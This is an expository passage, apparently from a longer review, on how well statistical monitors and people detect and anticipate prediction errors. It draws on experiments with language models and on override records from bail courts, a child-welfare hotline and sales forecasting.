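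Such a test can take a long time to detect a change. Suppose a monthly economic forecast had an average squared error of 4 on the old data, and conditions change so that the average becomes 7. Individual squared errors vary widely, with a standard deviation of 10. After 25 months, the average surprise loss of 3 has a standard error of 10/√25 = 2. It is therefore 1.5 standard errors above zero, short of the 1.64 that a test at the 5 percent level requires. After 36 months it is 1.8 standard errors above zero, which passes the threshold. This calculation ignores correlation between errors in neighbouring months, and correcting for it would usually lengthen the wait.

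One can also predict the next surprise loss by relating past ones to facts available at the time, such as interest rates. That could give an early warning, but only if the record contains enough earlier breakdowns to learn the relation from and the next breakdown resembles them.

Gibbs and Candès (2021) take a different approach with adaptive conformal intervals, which widen after misses instead of waiting for proof of a breakdown. Ordinary conformal prediction sets its intervals for a fixed miss rate, such as 10 percent. The adaptive version changes the rate after each outcome:

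new rate = old rate + γ·(target − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the rate adjusts. With a target of 10 percent and γ at 0.05, a miss lowers the rate by 4.5 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.5. If a temperature forecast has an interval of plus or minus 7 degrees and past errors follow a bell curve, one miss lowers the rate to 5.5 percent and widens the interval to about plus or minus 8 degrees. A second miss in a row lowers the rate to 1 percent and widens the interval to about 11. A third takes the rate below zero, and the interval becomes unlimited until enough hits bring the rate back above zero.

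These updates keep the long-run share of misses near the target under any pattern of data. Adding them up over T forecasts gives

share of misses − target = (first rate − last rate) / (γ·T)

The rate can't drift far below 0, where the interval is unlimited and never misses, or far above 1, where it is empty and always misses. The right side therefore shrinks as forecasts accumulate. With the settings above, the share of misses over 1,000 forecasts is within about 2 percentage points of the target. Like SafePredict, the method must be given every outcome and does nothing to prevent the first miss, however large.

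Quick detection is valuable when a bad stretch lasts much longer than the time needed to detect it. A service that forecasts daily and notices a problem after 10 bad days can still limit the damage on the remaining 90 days of a 100-day stretch. But a lender who sees the first defaults a year after making the loans has already made another year's worth of loans using the faulty model. If all the damage occurs on the first day, as in a sudden market crash, only an early warning would help, and early warnings are the hardest to test because such days are rare.

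### Three crises in thirty years

Suppose 360 months of data contain 3 months with a crisis, and an alarm sounds before all 3. If its false-alarm rate is 5 percent a month, it also sounds in about 18 of the other 357 months, so only about 14 percent of its alarms are correct. If every response costs the same, responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if preparing for a real crisis saves more than about seven times the cost of one response. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 1 percent would cut the false alarms to about 4 and raise the share of correct alarms to about 46 percent, but a stricter alarm might miss one of the crises.

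A perfect record on three crises also does not show that the hit rate is high. An alarm that catches 37 percent of crises has a 5 percent chance of catching three in a row (0.37³ is about 0.05), so the 95 percent lower bound on the hit rate is only about 37 percent. To raise the bound to 90 percent, the alarm would have to catch 29 crises without a miss, which would take 290 years at one crisis per decade. The false-alarm rate is much easier to estimate because there are 357 calm months.

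The way people choose and score an alarm can make its record even less informative. An alarm that sounds at random in 5 percent of months has a 1 in 8,000 chance of catching all three crises if it must sound in exactly the right month. But analysts may count a hit if the alarm sounds at any time in the year before a crisis, which raises its chance to 46 percent for each crisis and almost 10 percent for all three. Someone who tests 50 such alarms on the same history should expect about five to catch all three.

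## Experiments on whether people can anticipate errors

People can sometimes warn of an error when no algorithm could. For example, someone who hears that the town's only cinema has closed can warn that a model predicting a trip there will be wrong. Two kinds of experiment test this ability. In an anticipation experiment, participants judge whether a model will be right before they see its answer, or when the answer gives them no clue. In a detection experiment, they see the answer and decide whether to accept it. Anticipating errors can help a user decide which tasks to give a model, whereas detecting them only lets the user reject a wrong answer after the model has produced it.

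### Learning a model's error pattern

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used a game to test whether people can anticipate an AI system's errors. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI system called Marvin. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's advice, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that supplied the right answer but paid nothing. Accepting therefore paid off on average only if Marvin was more than 80 percent likely to be right, since 0.8 × 4 = 0.2 × 16. The rule that made an object defective was random, so workers could not judge the objects themselves and could earn money only by learning which kinds of object Marvin got wrong.

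Workers learned when Marvin made errors. In one worker's game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. She lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on those, then lost money on small blue ones, and only after about 45 rounds worked out that colour was irrelevant. On average, workers' earnings moved closer to the best possible earnings as the game went on.

How well workers learned depended on the pattern of errors. They scored higher when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores also generally fell when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider. Patterns with exceptions are also harder to learn, such as when a model is wrong about 90 percent of small circles and right about the rest. Exceptions can arise when the model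 uses a feature that the person can't see. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

The game was a favourable setting for learning when the AI would err, because workers saw the outcome after every object and the pattern of errors was simple and never changed. To remove spam, Bansal and colleagues also dropped the lowest-performing quarter of workers, some of whom may have been honest people who failed to learn. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment with a less encouraging result. Participants had to describe in their own words where an AI system did better or worse than people. Only half did so accurately, and that half then performed significantly better than the rest.

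### Generalising from one answer

Users cannot see how a language model answers every kind of question, so they infer from a few answers what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such inferences. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and from 22 tasks chosen to be hard for language models.

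For most random pairs of questions, participants did not change their estimates. A wrong answer was more likely to change them than a right one. The changes were regular enough that BERT, the older language model mentioned above, learned to predict whether people would change their estimates, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.81. A baseline that used only whether the first answer was right reached 0.60. A developer could therefore forecast to some extent where users will misplace their trust.

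Some of the participants' wrong inferences would have been reasonable if the model were a person. Llama-2-70B, a language model from Meta, solved a problem about income and saving but failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of players swapping positions in one football question but not in an almost identical one. In both cases, participants who had seen the correct answer raised their estimates of how likely the model was to get the other question right.

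Such inferences can make a better model less useful. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. B can answer every question A can, and more. But if users see that A is limited and give it only arithmetic, all of its answers are right. If they conclude that B can do any mathematics and give it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers are wrong.

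Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models. They scored eight models by how well people's expectations matched the models' answers, and varied how certain a user must be before relying on a model. For a user who requires 99 percent certainty, trusting a wrong answer counts 99 times as heavily as doubting a right one. The table gives the scores for four of the models, and higher scores are better.

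| Certainty required | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 has the best score of all eight models at 50 percent and the worst at 99 percent. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes are costly. However, the evidence for this reversal is weak. The expectations came from BERT's simulation of people, not from the participants. In the last row, a model's score is almost exactly one minus the average expectation of success on the questions it got wrong. The simulated users therefore gave Alpaca about a 61 percent chance of success on the questions it failed, and GPT-4 about 62 or 63 percent. The test used 500 random pairs of questions. If GPT-4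 failed on a quarter of them, its score in the last row depends on about 125 failures, and a difference this small may well be due to chance.

For each of the eight models, simulated users who had seen one answer still expected success in more than 60 percent of the cases in which the model would fail. The answer they saw was usually to an unrelated question, so it gave them little information for predicting these failures.

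### Errors on easy questions

People who have no record of a model's errors may try to predict them from how hard a question looks. Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* summarises a 2024 *Nature* study of this by Lexin Zhou and colleagues. The language models were less accurate on questions that people find hard, but they also made errors on easy ones, so users could not safely skip checking at any level of difficulty. The newer models had improved mainly on hard questions. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones as correct, even when they could reply "I'm not sure".

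Perceived difficulty is still useful as a warning, even though no level of difficulty is safe. Suppose a user asks 900 easy questions, of which the model gets 5 percent wrong, and 100 hard ones, of which it gets 40 percent wrong. If the user checks only the hard questions, 40 percent of the checks find an error, which is a high precision. But the model gets 45 easy questions and 40 hard ones wrong, so the user catches only 47 percent of the errors. If the next version of the model halves its error rate on hard questions and does no better on easy ones, a user who still checks only the hard questions catches 31 percent.

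People probably expect language models to answer easy questions correctly because humans who can do hard tasks can usually do easier ones. Someone who can solve a doctoral problem in mathematics, for example, can almost always add two numbers. A language model learns from text and may acquire abilities in a different order. The ADeLe assessors described earlier predicted errors fairly well from ratings of 18 separate demands, so the features of a question can help predict whether a model will fail. People may miss these errors because they combine all the demands into a single impression of difficulty.

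Developers have since replaced the models in both studies with much stronger ones, so the error rates are out of date. According to Universitat Politècnica de València, the mismatch with human ideas of difficulty persisted in OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but developers have replaced those models too. The way people generalise may also have changed, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, because many more people now use language models every day. A newer experiment, from December 2025, tested whether people can learn a language model's weaknesses, but it used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is weaker than GPT-4.

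### Teaching people the patterns

People who don't discover a model's weaknesses on their own could be told about them. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes showing users how well a system performs on particular groups of cases. Mozannar and colleagues automated this idea. Their algorithm searches past cases for groups in which people relied on the model when they should have ignored it, or ignored it when they should have relied on it. A language model then describes each group in words. To learn about each group, participants try one example, find out whether they and the model were right, and read the description along with advice to use or ignore the model.

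The experiment's two tasks were spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads and answering MMLU questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo. Each condition had about 50 participants. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Traffic lights | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| Model alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person with model, no lessons | 77.2 | 75.0 |
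| Person with model, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Person with model, advice on screen but no lessons | 81.4 | 69.8 |

Lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, a statistically significant gain. It's less clear that the patterns caused it. Simpler lessons, based on groups found by another algorithm, raised accuracy to 80.4 percent. That is 2.2 points lower than with the original lessons, a difference only slightly larger than its standard error. Practice with feedback may account for part of the gain.

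Lessons made no detectable difference on the MMLU questions. The estimated effect was −0.6 points with a standard error of about 2.4, so the data are compatible with a gain of 4 points. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that participants had little to correct because GPT-3.5-turbo was so much better than they were. They also note that its one-sentence explanations sometimes included statements that it could not answer, which would have warned participants without lessons.

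Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, suspected that team accuracy was the wrong measure, because a person may correctly foresee that the model will fail and still be unable to answer the question. They repeated the MMLU experiment with the same descriptions but asked participants only whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. Twenty participants each judged 20 questions, took the lessons, and then judged the same questions again in a new order.

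Eighteen of the 20 scored higher after the lessons. The average gain was 20 percentage points for people without graduate training in computer science and 11 points for those with it. Cohen's d, a measure of effect size, was 0.88, which is usually considered large. Judging by the published p-value of 0.0009, this d is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the individual gains, so it is not comparable with effect sizes from experiments that compare two separate groups.

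The results varied widely between subjects. The table shows the percentage of judgments that the study counted as correct for some of them.

| Subject | Before lessons | After lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13 | 87 |
| Elementary mathematics | 60 | 92 |
| High-school computer science | 33 | 33 |
| High-school statistics | 50 | 31 |
| Machine learning | 50 | 8 |
| Moral scenarios | 64 | 12 |
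| Questions that match no description | 0 | 63 |

The lessons named most of the subjects that improved, but none of the four that got worse. Participants seem to have applied the lessons' descriptions to those four anyway. The lessons described GPT-3.5-turbo as doing well on questions related to sociology, and participants apparently applied this to questions about moral scenarios. They expected the model to fail on 16 of these questions before the lessons, and on only 3 afterwards. Even when a description is correct, users can misjudge which cases it covers.

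The lessons may not explain all of the overall gain. Stringham and colleagues describe no control group that judged the questions twice without lessons, so some of the gain could come from seeing the questions again. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, recruited through the researchers' own network, and they may have tried harder than ordinary users. The researchers had first tried paid crowdsourced workers, but many gave nonsensical reasons or misunderstood the task. Even after clearer instructions, the researchers trusted only two of six workers to have understood it.

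The scoring is a more serious problem. The study appears to have counted a judgment as correct if it agreed with the lessons, whether or not GPT-3.5-turbo had answered the question correctly. According to a caption, users are assessed on "whether they select the correct options based on the onboarding". This would also explain why participants scored exactly zero before the lessons on questions that match no description, since they could not yet know that "uncertain" was the required reply. Five of the 20 questions were of this kind. If the overall score includes them, their rise from 0 to 63 percent adds about 16 points, most of the average gain. The experiment is good evidence that people can learn and apply rules about a model, but much weaker evidence that they can then foresee its actual errors.

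### Why better anticipation may not improve results

The results of the two experiments are compatible even if participants in the second did learn to anticipate errors. A warning improves accuracy only if the person does better than the model on the flagged cases. Stringham and colleagues consider a group of questions worth teaching if the model gets at least one in three wrong. At that threshold, the model is right 67 percent of the time, whereas Mozannar and colleagues' participants averaged 53 percent without help. If participants do no better than that average on such a group, they lose 14 correct answers per 100 questions by following the advice to ignore the model. They would do better to look the answer up or ask an expert, but the experiment did not allow that.

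The descriptions were also imprecise. Stringham and colleagues scored how well automatically generated descriptions matched known groups of questions that a model often gets wrong, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The method of Mozannar and colleagues scored 3.25 at best. Simply giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common often scored higher, and nearly reached 4 in several tests.

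Stronger models may have fewer error patterns that people can be taught to recognize. On a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five groups that met the one-in-three threshold, and these contained 37.6 percent of its errors. GPT-4o had only one such group, which contained 11.2 percent of its errors. Someone who learned to recognize that group perfectly would still miss almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors on these problems. A lower threshold would cover more errors but cause more false alarms.

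### Spotting a wrong answer

Stringham and colleagues cite four experiments, including Green and Chen's from 2019, as evidence that people struggle to tell when an AI system is likely to be wrong, even when they have information about the individual case. Detecting errors this way should be easier than anticipating them.

A recent experiment on lie detection shows how much accuracy can be lost. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of surgery, car accidents and missed deadlines were truthful. Each participant read ten accounts, each shown with a supposed AI system's verdict on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to 50 (certainly true), and gave their own verdict on the same scale. The researchers generated the verdicts without an AI system, making them right 89 percent of the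 time for some participants and 54 percent for the others. They told participants which figure applied.

The accurate system alone distinguished truthful accounts from lies with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, but participants who saw its verdicts reached only 0.76. With the inaccurate system, participants reached 0.57, which was not statistically significantly different from the system's own 0.54. Loconte and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an algorithm detected lies with 69 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule it.

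Overruling the system lowers accuracy so much here because untrained people detect lies only slightly better than chance. Suppose a person is right 55 percent of the time, independently of a system that is right 89 percent of the time. In 1,000 cases they would disagree in about 461, and the system would be right in about 400 of these. Only 13 percent of the person's overrides would be correct, and overriding improves accuracy only if more than half are. People do not seem to realise this, since participants who thought they could outperform the system departed further from its verdicts.

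Loconte and colleagues also found that participants departed further from confident verdicts than from hesitant ones, especially when the verdict was "lie". They attribute this partly to people's general assumption that others are honest and to the social cost of a false accusation. But the system's confidence was random, so a hesitant verdict was as reliable as a confident one. The experiment therefore can't show whether people could use a real model's confidence to find its errors. Participants could only use their own reading of the account to judge whether a verdict was wrong.

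### Averaging at a fixed weight

The same results may have a simpler explanation. Suppose participants formed their own view of each account and then averaged it with the system's verdict at a fixed weight w:

final verdict = w·(own view) + (1 − w)·(system's verdict)

The person's final answer then differs from the system's prediction by w times the gap between that prediction and the person's own view. If the person's own view is near the middle of the scale, the final answer will differ more from the prediction as the system becomes more confident, even if the person has no particular dislike of confident predictions.

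The published averages allow a rough estimate of w, the weight participants gave their own views. On a scale from 0 to 100, the system's verdicts averaged about 25 when it said "lie" and about 75 when it said "true". With the inaccurate system, participants' verdicts averaged 21.8 points higher than the system's when it said "lie" and 7.8 points lower when it said "true". If participants' own views were about the same on average in both cases, w is (21.8 + 7.8) / 50, or about 0.59. With the accurate system, it is (17.0 + 2.7) / 50, or about 0.39. By this estimate, participants trusted the better system more, as they should, but still gave almost 40 percent of the weight to their own unreliable views. Because the calculation uses averages, it can't show that any individual used a fixed weight.

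A fixed weight causes a further problem, called naive advice weighting, when a person has private information. The person should rely on the model except when they know something relevant that it doesn't take into account. In a variation on Meehl's example, suppose a model gives a man a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema every Friday. This is right except on one Friday in 50, when an injury keeps him at home. An observer knows about the injuries but on ordinary Fridays guesses that the chance is 60 percent. The table compares three ways to use the observer's judgment, measured by the average squared distance between the resulting forecast and the true probability.

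| Method | Ordinary Friday | Friday with an injury | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the model | 90% | 90% | 0.016 |
| Average the two equally | 75% | 45% | 0.026 |
| Override only for injuries | 90% | 0% | 0 |

Averaging makes the forecast worse than the model alone, even though the observer has information that would make it perfect. The observer's hunches add a little error on 49 Fridays, and on the fiftieth the average gives the valuable fact only half the weight it should have. Giving the observer a lower fixed weight would reduce the error on ordinary Fridays, but would also make less use of what the observer knows about injuries. The earlier result that averaging can halve the squared error does not apply here, because the observer and the model are not equally good.

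### Fluent answers and rare errors

Fluent wording also makes errors harder to detect. People often hesitate when they don't know something, and they will often say so when they can't solve a problem. According to Universitat Politècnica de València, newer language models in the 2024 study were much more likely to give a wrong answer than to decline, and they did not decline more often as questions became harder. A wrong answer can therefore read just like a right one. By contrast, the participants whom Mozannar and colleagues tested did get a warning when GPT-3.5-turbo responded that a question lacked the necessary information. Explanations don't reliably help, since Stringham and colleagues cite research showing that they can lead people to trust a model when it is wrong.

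The other condition is that errors are rare. If a worker needs to see five errors of one kind to recognise the pattern, and the model makes such an error in one case in ten, 50 cases will usually be enough. If it makes one in 1,000 cases, the worker needs to see about 5,000 and learn the outcome of each. Meanwhile, a long run of correct answers gives the worker good reason to stop checking. In the lie-detection experiment, participants with the accurate system saw on average only about one wrong verdict among their ten accounts, too few to learn when the system fails.

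### What laboratory tasks leave out

Most of these experiments gave people no information that the model lacked. In Marvin's game, the machine could use every feature that the worker saw, and sometimes more. On the traffic lights and the MMLU questions, the person and the model worked from the same photograph or text. Bansal and colleagues mention a doctor who knows whether a patient takes her medicine, which her electronic record may not show, but their experiment gave participants no such knowledge. Researchers could test the effect of this kind of knowledge by giving participants a relevant fact that the model lacks on a few cases and irrelevant facts on others. They would then know exactly when an override was justified.

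The participants also lacked experience. They were mostly crowd workers with no particular knowledge of the subject, and a typical session lasted 12 minutes in Vafa and colleagues' survey and 16 in the lie-detection experiment. A radiologist may work with the same system for years and notice that it fails on images from one old scanner. But long-term users may also learn the wrong lesson if they find out outcomes late or never. Records of overrides by judges, social workers and managers are better evidence of what people learn from long use.

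The tasks also differed from the problem of rare, large errors. GPT-3.5-turbo was wrong on 27 percent of the MMLU questions and the traffic-light detector on 21 percent of the photographs, so participants encountered errors often. Answers were either right or wrong, so participants did not have to judge how large an error would be. The researchers also did not change the relation between inputs and outcomes partway through, as the closure of the cinema does, so they did not test whether people would notice such a change before the errors began.

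## Override records from courts, welfare agencies and businesses

Judges, social workers and sales planners often know things about a case that a model doesn't, and many of them use the same model for years. Participants in most laboratory experiments had neither the extra information nor the long experience. But records of real overrides often can't show whether an override was right, because the override prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened otherwise. If an algorithm recommends releasing a defendant before trial and a judge detains him, nobody learns whether he would have missed his court date.

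### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a judge overrides an algorithm 20 times. She releases ten defendants whom it would have detained, and three of them fail to appear in court. She also detains ten whom it would have released. The court's records don't show how many of those ten would have failed to appear if released. If all of them would have, her overrides prevented ten failures and allowed three. If none would have, she detained ten people unnecessarily and still allowed three failures.

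Researchers can't observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in courts, calls this the selective label problem. Assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score doesn't solve it, because judges may know things that the score leaves out. For example, if a judge detained a man because he had threatened a witness, and the score leaves out such threats, he was probably a greater risk than other people with his score. Researchers want to find out whether judges have useful private information, and the assumption presupposes that they don't.

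Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe an omitted payoff problem, which arises when a decision has aims besides preventing the predicted outcome. For example, a judge may imprison a man because his crime was serious, even though she expects him never to offend again. She has departed from the risk score without disputing it, so her decision can't count as a failed prediction.

### Sixty-two bail judges

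The omitted payoff problem is smaller for bail decisions, where the law often gives judges a single aim. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm assigned points for facts such as a defendant's age and past convictions, and recommended detaining those with the highest scores. The law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, either of which Angelova and colleagues call misconduct.

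The judges overrode the algorithm in 18 percent of cases. They released 54 percent of the defendants it would have detained and detained 12 percent of those it would have released. Because the algorithm recommended release more than five times as often as detention, over half of the overrides were detentions, and no one can observe how those defendants would have behaved if released. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranges from zero to 98 percent, depending on what one assumes about the detained defendants.

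To narrow this range, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. The judges' release rates ran from just over 70 to more than 95 percent, and a strict judge may see little misconduct simply because she releases few people. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, the comparison is with the 80 percent who had the lowest scores:

difference = misconduct rate among the judge's releases − misconduct rate among the algorithm's releases

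The difference is zero for a judge who accepts the algorithm's ranking of defendants but prefers to release more or fewer of them. It is positive if her own ranking is worse than the algorithm's and negative if it is better.

The misconduct rate among defendants the judge released is on record, but the rate for those the algorithm would have released is not, because some of them were in jail. Within the same kind of shift, the court's rota assigns cases to judges effectively at random, so the judges see similar defendants on average. If one judge released everyone below a certain score, the misconduct rate among those defendants would measure the group's risk, and that measure would also apply to other judges' defendants with such scores.

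Where no judge released the whole group, Angelova and colleagues extrapolated from the trend across judges. For example, if judges who release 80 percent of the group see 12 percent misconduct and those who release 90 percent see 13 percent, extending the straight line gives 14 percent for a judge who releases everyone. Repeating this for a series of scores gave them the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

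Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15 percent. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants at random. Angelova and colleagues report these figures in their working paper and repeat the 90 and 10 percent in the abstract of the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*. Judges whose estimated misconduct was one point higher than others' in the first half of their cases averaged about 0.7 points higher in the second half, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

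Judges who follow an algorithm in four cases out of five can do worse than a lottery, because the algorithm itself is only slightly better than a lottery when most defendants go free. The estimated misconduct rate is 14.7 percent for all defendants and 13.8 percent for those the algorithm recommends releasing. Bad overrides can easily cancel an advantage of less than one percentage point.

The comparison with a lottery is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share of judges who did worse than random could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 97 percent. It also implies a surprisingly low misconduct rate for the people in jail, had they been released. The judges released 83 percent of defendants, who had a misconduct rate of 15.9 percent. If the rate for all defendants is 14.7 percent, the rate for the people in jail would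 have been only about 9 percent. When Angelova and colleagues allow the trend line to curve, the overall estimate falls to 13.5 percent and the rate for the people in jail falls to about 2 percent, which is hard to believe because high scores were common in that group.

The comparison with the algorithm is more robust. In one check, Angelova and colleagues extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and considered the best and worst cases for the remaining defendants. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. A more sophisticated algorithm raised the share to 95 percent.

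The estimate also assumes that judges were trying only to prevent misconduct. A judge who cared mainly about violent crime might look bad because the measure gives missed court dates the same weight. But the results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed dates, only new arrests, or only arrests for violence. When they weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. At least 74 percent of judges also did worse in every group of defendants the researchers examined by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge.

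### What the better judges did

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar scores, and gave similar weight to the facts it used. To test whether private information explained the difference in results, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only those facts. The better judges' decisions led to less misconduct than their model's, while the weaker judges' decisions led to more than their model's. Whatever else influenced the judges seems to have helped the better ones and misled the others.

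Much of that private information was in writing. The judges usually decided by reading a report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. The report included information the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address and a pretrial officer's notes about threats or mental illness. The weaker judges were more likely than the better ones to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither predicts misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult and people with aggravating factors in the officer's notes, although these factors do predict misconduct.

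The weaker judges also reacted more strongly to irrelevant news. After a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the extra detentions did not detectably reduce the misconduct rate among the people they released, and release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift.

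In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less on demographic facts such as race. The better judges did not stand out in years of experience or in having a law degree, but former police officers were less likely to be in the group. The evidence on what made judges better is weaker than the evidence that they differed. The "better" group includes every judge whose probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 percent, so some of its members may not have beaten the algorithm.

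The better judges may also owe part of their success to preventing misconduct rather than predicting it. They were 12.8 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9.3 points more likely to set conditions about drugs or alcohol, whereas the weaker judges more often demanded cash. If treatment keeps a released defendant out of trouble, the misconduct rate among the defendants a judge releases falls even if she foresaw nothing that the algorithm missed. Cash bail can worsen her record, because defendants who cannot pay stay in jail, and a judge who misjudges what they can afford may detain people she meant to release.

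The 90 percent figure comes from one court and one algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a randomised trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) of another risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, in which the score's recommendations alone would have misclassified more defendants than judges did without the score. They also report an estimate by Rambachan (2024), from a different set of bail cases, that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic prediction errors. Because 20 percent is a minimum, it doesn't contradict the 90 percent figure, but it shows how much estimates can vary with the court, the comparison and the assumptions.

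### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a rare test of whether experienced staff go against wrong scores. Workers on the county's hotline take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. In August 2016 they began to see a score from 1 to 20 that combined the risk that the authorities would remove a child from home with the risk of another call about the child. If the risk of removal was in the top range, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

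The fault made database queries return zeros for some of the model's inputs, so some scores were wrong, though most were close to the correct ones. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both sets of scores.

| Score on the worker's screen | Correct score | Share of calls investigated |
|---|---|---|
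| 11 to 15 | Higher | Almost 60% |
| 11 to 15 | The same or lower | About 30% |
| Top range | Any | 66% |
| Top range | Below the top range | 57% |

The workers investigated more of the calls whose scores were too low, and fewer of those that the fault had put in the top range. Below the top range, they were not much better at avoiding calls whose scores were too high. The results of the investigations supported their choices. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency accepted more than half of the families for services when the score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. But this check also has the selective-outcome problem, because nobody visited the families whose calls were turned down.

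The workers paid some attention to the new tool. After it arrived, they investigated 71 percent of the calls whose correct risk of removal was in the top range, up from 58 percent before, while the overall share of calls investigated stayed at about 45 percent.

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the workers' access to other information. The workers heard the call itself and could look up the county's records, where the correct values were still available. They had also learned the job without a score and knew how to read those records. A worker who starts after the tool is introduced may never learn that skill. The screen showed only the score, not its inputs, which may have given workers a reason to open the records.

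Workers could depart from the score more often when it was wrong without recognising the error, because judging each call from the correct records, without considering the score's reliability, would have the same effect. Calls that belonged in the top range had about the same chance of an investigation whatever score was on the screen. The workers corrected many individual cases, but they don't appear to have recognised that the system had a fault, and apparently nobody gave the more useful warning that the scores as a whole had become unreliable. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers might have found the fault if the screen had displayed the inputs.

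The errors in this case were also unusually easy to detect. The model had false inputs and the workers had true ones, so a careful look at the file could reveal the problem. When a model has the right inputs and is still wrong about a family, checking those inputs won't reveal the error. Recommended sentences in Maryland are a partial parallel, because clerical errors had made some of them too long or too short. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but often followed ones that were too low for violent offences. People who can correct errors in one direction may therefore accept errors in the other.

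### Demand forecasts and hiring

Sales records avoid most of the selective-outcome problem, because a company sees how much customers buy whatever it forecast. The problem remains when a product sells out, because a shop that orders 80 units and sells them all can't know whether it could have sold 100.

Many companies start with a simple computer forecast, which planners then adjust. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues explain in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006) that the usual method uses only a product's past sales, and that planners are supposed to add what they know about exceptional circumstances, such as a promotion next month.

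Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, found that planners' upward adjustments to sales forecasts were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones. Planners also moved forecasts in the wrong direction more often when they raised them, which suggests a general optimism about sales. Fildes and colleagues then developed statistical models to correct for such biases.

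Suppose planners always raise the computer's forecast by 30 units when they expect a good month, but sales in those months exceed that forecast by only 10 units on average. The company should apply a third of each increase. If the same planners always cut the forecast by 20 units when they expect a bad month, and sales then fall below it by 18 on average, the company should apply nine-tenths of each cut. Applying the same fraction to both would make the cuts too small or leave the increases too large.

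The size of a change also matters, but it is harder for an outsider to judge. Even a change in the right direction makes a forecast worse if it is more than twice as large as the forecast's error. With small changes, the risk is that planners may be responding to random fluctuations instead of real news. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, cite research in which such changes often lowered accuracy.

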